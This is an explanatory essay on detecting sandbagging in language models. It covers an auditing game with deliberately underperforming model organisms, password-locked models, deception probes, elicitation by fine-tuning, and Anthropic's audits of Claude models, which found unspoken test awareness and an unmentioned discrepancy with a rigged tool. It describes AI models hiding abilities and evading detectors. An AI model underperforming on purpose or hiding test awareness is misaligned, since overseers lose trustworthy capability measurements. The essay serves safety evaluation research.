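*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, published in December 2025 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes an attempt to reach similar verdicts under realistic conditions. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two performed well below their ability on at least one test, and the other three were benign. A blue team of the same size had to determine which models were benign, without knowing how the red team had made them.

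The five tests covered reasoning, programming, science questions, tic-tac-toe and capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must hack into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

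| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign, but overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on capture-the-flag, and overuses double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

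The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. The percentages are probably exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagging model and at most 50% for a benign one.

A wrong prior can mislead an auditor. The model Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the blue team also had as a trusted reference. The team expected the models it was auditing to be more capable than the reference, so it found Yew's ordinary mistakes suspicious.

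The probes detected deception, so they could indicate that a model was holding back but not what it was able to do. They gave Cedar high scores on many of the tests and were arguably the most successful method in the first phase, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. In Baobab and Oak, double negatives triggered the probes, and the team had no clean way to correct for this. On tic-tac-toe, the probes tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played well than when it blundered. Training pressure can also weaken internal detectors, but the game didn't test this.

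In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned models on a single transcript of another model solving one of the test tasks. It repeated the training many times and kept the version that improved the most. Cedar improved greatly on the tests where it had been sandbagging, which exposed the sandbagging. But some benign models improved too. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on the science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on some of the reasoning tasks. Most models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the transcript.

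The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on capture-the-flag. When the researchers trained it after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 points, although giving it the password raised its score by only 13. A large gain after training therefore doesn't measure how much ability a model was hiding. Some of the gain may come from ability that ordinary prompting doesn't bring out, and some from what the model learned from the transcript.

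The researchers conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. This matters to a developer who wants to know whether the model can hack, because they don't need to know why it scored badly before. A false positive in the game, such as Baobab's gain on science questions, may be a better estimate of what the model can do.

### Checking the detector without labels

Comparing a model's test scores with its scores on ordinary conversations can adjust for a shift in scores. The blue team did this with a small set of baseline conversations, and Maple's scores looked suspiciously high. The researchers later found that the difference disappeared with a larger and more varied baseline. The method also assumes that the model is honest in the baseline conversations. If it isn't, its baseline scores will be too high, and deceptive answers on the test may look normal.

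A baseline could correct a shift that affects all of a capability detector's scores equally, but it couldn't show whether the detector still responds to the capability. To check that, the developer needs a positive control, which is a case where the detector should fire.

As a positive control for its deception probes, the blue team told each model to underperform and checked whether probe scores rose as test scores fell. The probe scores didn't rise on Oak, so the team rightly disregarded Oak's probes.

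By analogy with the auditing game, a developer could teach a copy of the new model to hack and see whether the detector's score rises, though this is not an established method for capabilities. If the score stayed low on a copy that could clearly hack, a low score on the original would be very little evidence that it can't. If the score rose, that would be some reassurance that the detector works on the new model, but an ability learned from a few demonstrations may have a different signature from one acquired in general training.

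The control also has a practical drawback, because teaching the copy requires correct demonstrations of hacking, and training on them is already a form of elicitation. If the copy learned to hack after one or two demonstrations, the developer would have good evidence that the original had a latent ability, regardless of the detector's result. It might be more useful to teach the copy a harmless skill, such as solving a particular kind of puzzle, and test a second detector built for that skill from the same older models. A successful test would show that detectors made this way can work on the new model, but not that the hacking detector does.

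Removing the ability from a copy would test for false alarms in the same way, but it is harder to confirm that the ability is gone, because a copy that scores badly after such training may still have it. The auditing game's rules didn't allow benign models to score more than five points below the models they were made from. The researchers say they needed this rule because they had no reliable way to verify that a model had lost an ability.

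### Combining detectors

Two detectors are better than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose each detector flags 90% of models that have the capability and 10% of models that don't, and the new model has a 5% prior probability of having it. An alarm from one detector raises that probability to 32%. Alarms from both raise it to 81% if their errors are independent, but only to 45% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the detectors always make the same errors, it stays at 32%.

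Two probes trained on the same older models would probably share many errors, since both would learn whatever shortcuts the data contained. The blue team's probes at a middle layer and the final layer both gave high scores on Cedar, but they were trained on the same kind of examples, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A probe and a test of how the mechanism works would be more independent. But both could miss a hacking method that none of the older models used, so even negative results from both would be weak evidence against a new kind of ability.

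### Using an alarm to direct elicitation

A 32% chance that the model has the ability is too low to conclude that it does, but it is a good reason to put more effort into elicitation. If elicitation then produces a working attack, the model can hack, and the detector's error rates no longer matter. An internal signal may also help researchers choose which part of the model to change.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* tests this with a signature of sandbagging rather than of the underlying ability. The researchers gave four models of 20 to 70 billion parameters the same questions under two prompts, one asking for correct answers and one giving an incentive to answer wrongly. For each prompt, they measured how strongly the outputs of each pair of attention heads varied together and connected the top 25% of pairs. They also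 grouped similar heads into communities.

When the models sandbagged, their heads had fewer connections within their own communities. The share of possible connections fell by only 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points, but it fell in all four models and with all four sorting methods. Rewording the honest prompt changed the share by at most 0.24 points.

The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections. This recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off random heads did on average, and accuracy under the honest prompt fell by at most 1.25 points. They also tried training only those heads on correct answers. With Qwen3-32B on general-knowledge questions, this gave 70% accuracy, compared with 64% for fine-tuning the whole model. Accuracy also varied much less over five runs, with a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 19.

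For a harder test, they used model organisms from the Elicitation Game, a 2025 study in which Hofstätter and colleagues compared ways of recovering abilities that models show only when given a password. Some models had an ordinary lock, and others had a more resistant one made by circuit breaking. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous weapons, putting a few worked examples in the prompt or writing the start of the model's answer often recovered the ability, but steering didn't. Programming tasks were harder, and prompting couldn't recover the ability of the circuit-broken models. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

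The later study found fine-tuning less reliable on these models. The table shows the accuracy the study reported for two password-locked and two circuit-broken models, all based on Mistral.

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, chat | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
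| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Training the selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Training the selected heads was the only method that worked reasonably well on all four models, which supports using an internal signal to guide elicitation. But on the two locked models, simple prompting did about as well or better without training. Switching off the selected heads while prompting added at most 1.4 points on any of the four models, so most of the benefit came from selecting heads and then training them.

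These results also complicate the comparison with the auditing game, where a single demonstration was enough to recover each sandbagging model's performance. The studies used different models, tests and training settings, so a failed attempt at fine-tuning may show only that one way of doing it doesn't work. A developer should try several settings before concluding that a low score reflects the model's actual ability.

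The models in all of these experiments had the ability, so the experiments don't show what the selected heads would do in a model that lacks it. Like fine-tuning, training the heads requires correct answers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* suggests reinforcement learning for tasks where people can judge a result but not demonstrate it. Where people can't judge the result either, the developer may have to train the model on other tasks and hope that it also stops holding back on this one. This worked for Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but not for Oak, which sandbagged on only one kind of task.

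### Whether internal evidence can stand alone

The detector may fire when elicitation finds nothing. Ryan Greenblatt discusses a similar problem for misalignment in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*. He argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to persuade enough people to take costly action, such as withdrawing a model. Even if the method had strong theoretical and experimental support, decision-makers would have to trust a reading they couldn't check. He thinks the evidence must come at least partly from behaviour that people can understand.

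Greenblatt still sees several uses for internal methods. They could help researchers find an input that makes a model misbehave, or support one explanation of behaviour already observed. Staff who trust a detector could take precautions that require little effort without convincing everyone else. A company could also commit in advance to a response if the detector fires, to avoid arguing about the evidence afterwards.

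His argument is about what will persuade people, so it doesn't show that internal readings are wrong. It also seems less of an obstacle to detecting capabilities than to detecting misalignment, because a developer can ask a model to hack a practice system today and train it to try harder, while a misaligned model might behave well until a rare opportunity arises. The problem remains for abilities that are too difficult or dangerous to test directly.

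Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argues for studying models that people can't tell apart by their behaviour. Two models may give the same answers on every available test for different reasons, and later differ on inputs that nobody could test. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at how the models reach their answers.

Marks and his colleagues demonstrated this with a classifier built from Pythia-70M. They trained it on biographies in which gender and profession always matched, so it could predict the right label from either. They then used a sparse autoencoder to identify the 67 features that contributed most to its answers, 55 of which appeared to concern gender. Removing those 55 raised the classifier's accuracy at predicting profession from 62% to 89% on biographies balanced so that gender gave no information about profession. Retraining its final step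 on the original biographies raised accuracy to 93%, as high as with training on balanced data.

A model that can't hack and a model that hides its ability to hack could give identical answers on a test. Looking inside the models could help tell them apart, but a hidden ability is much harder to recognise than a feature like gender. Marks expects researchers to have similar trouble distinguishing the features of a classifier that tracks what is true from those of one that tracks what clever people believe. Researchers usually interpret features by looking at which texts activate them, and what is true and what clever people believe may coincide on all the texts they can label.

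Greenblatt and Marks can therefore both be right about the developer's case. If two models have equally low scores but differ internally, that difference is a reason to investigate one of them further, even if it isn't enough to support a public claim that the model can hack.

### What Anthropic does in practice

Anthropic used internal methods in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release in early 2026, mostly to study the model's behaviour and its awareness of being tested. One was the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe in detail. It consists of two language models. The first, $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a short text, and the second, $R$, tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training minimises the average error

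$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

An autoencoder can be trained without labels and without deciding in advance what to look for. Its reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variation in activations. An autoencoder trained on one version of a model also seems to work on versions with further training, though this wasn't studied carefully.

In one case from the audit, Opus 4.6 received an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The autoencoder's texts suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate method that traces which features influence an answer supported this. This is internal evidence that the model used an ability, but the researchers were trying to explain the misreported result, and they could have established the ability by simply asking the model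 to solve the problem.

They also used the autoencoder to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. On each of 16 evaluations, nine of which tested capability, they read the texts it produced for 50 tokens of each response and counted the responses where at least one text referred to being evaluated. More than 5% of responses met this criterion on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its answers. In real coding sessions, the share was 4%. For one programming benchmark, the texts sometimes included the benchmark's name.

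A model that recognises a capability test could choose to underperform on it, but these readings don't show that it did. The texts also contain many false details about what the model has read, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in themes that recur over several tokens and check important claims by other means. They warn that a figure of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. Each text takes about 500 tokens to write, so producing one for every token of a long hacking attempt is impractical.

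Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes a more direct check for hidden ability. Anthropic steered the model away from its internal representations of being tested and of refusing requests while it answered two sets of practical biology questions. If either had been causing the model to hold back, its score should have risen. The score didn't change significantly, and Anthropic concluded that there was no evidence of sandbagging.

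This check changes the model's behaviour through its internals, but the conclusion comes from its test scores. A null result is also weaker evidence if the steering works poorly. In a separate blackmail scenario, the same kind of steering almost eliminated the model's comments about being tested, but an activation oracle still detected fairly high rates of unspoken recognition. The steering may have left some of that recognition in place on the biology questions too.

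Anthropic also looked for sandbagging in what the model wrote, and says it had another model grade 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. The blogger thezvi quotes this account in *Claude Opus 4.6* and objects that a model hiding its abilities might not say so in its visible reasoning.

Anthropic's later verdicts on dangerous capabilities rest mainly on tests and expert judgment. In September 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Later that month, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same two conclusions because the model performed much like Mythos 5.1 across the tests and shared several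 of its disqualifying weaknesses.

For AI research ability, the Opus 5.5 card cites outside testing and "internal measures", which track how much AI has sped up the company's own development, not the model's activations or weights. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 has a similar structure, with sections on automated biology tests, a capability trend and internal measures of AI research. None of the evidence these cards summarise for their capability verdicts comes from examining the model's internals.

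The same is true of the biology evidence for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November 2026 (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Expert teams used the model for up to 16 hours on difficult research tasks, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review that includes these results, thezvi agrees that the model falls short of the higher biology threshold but complains that Anthropic doesn't say what result would have crossed it. A developer can therefore lack a clear cut-off even when all the evidence comes from behaviour.
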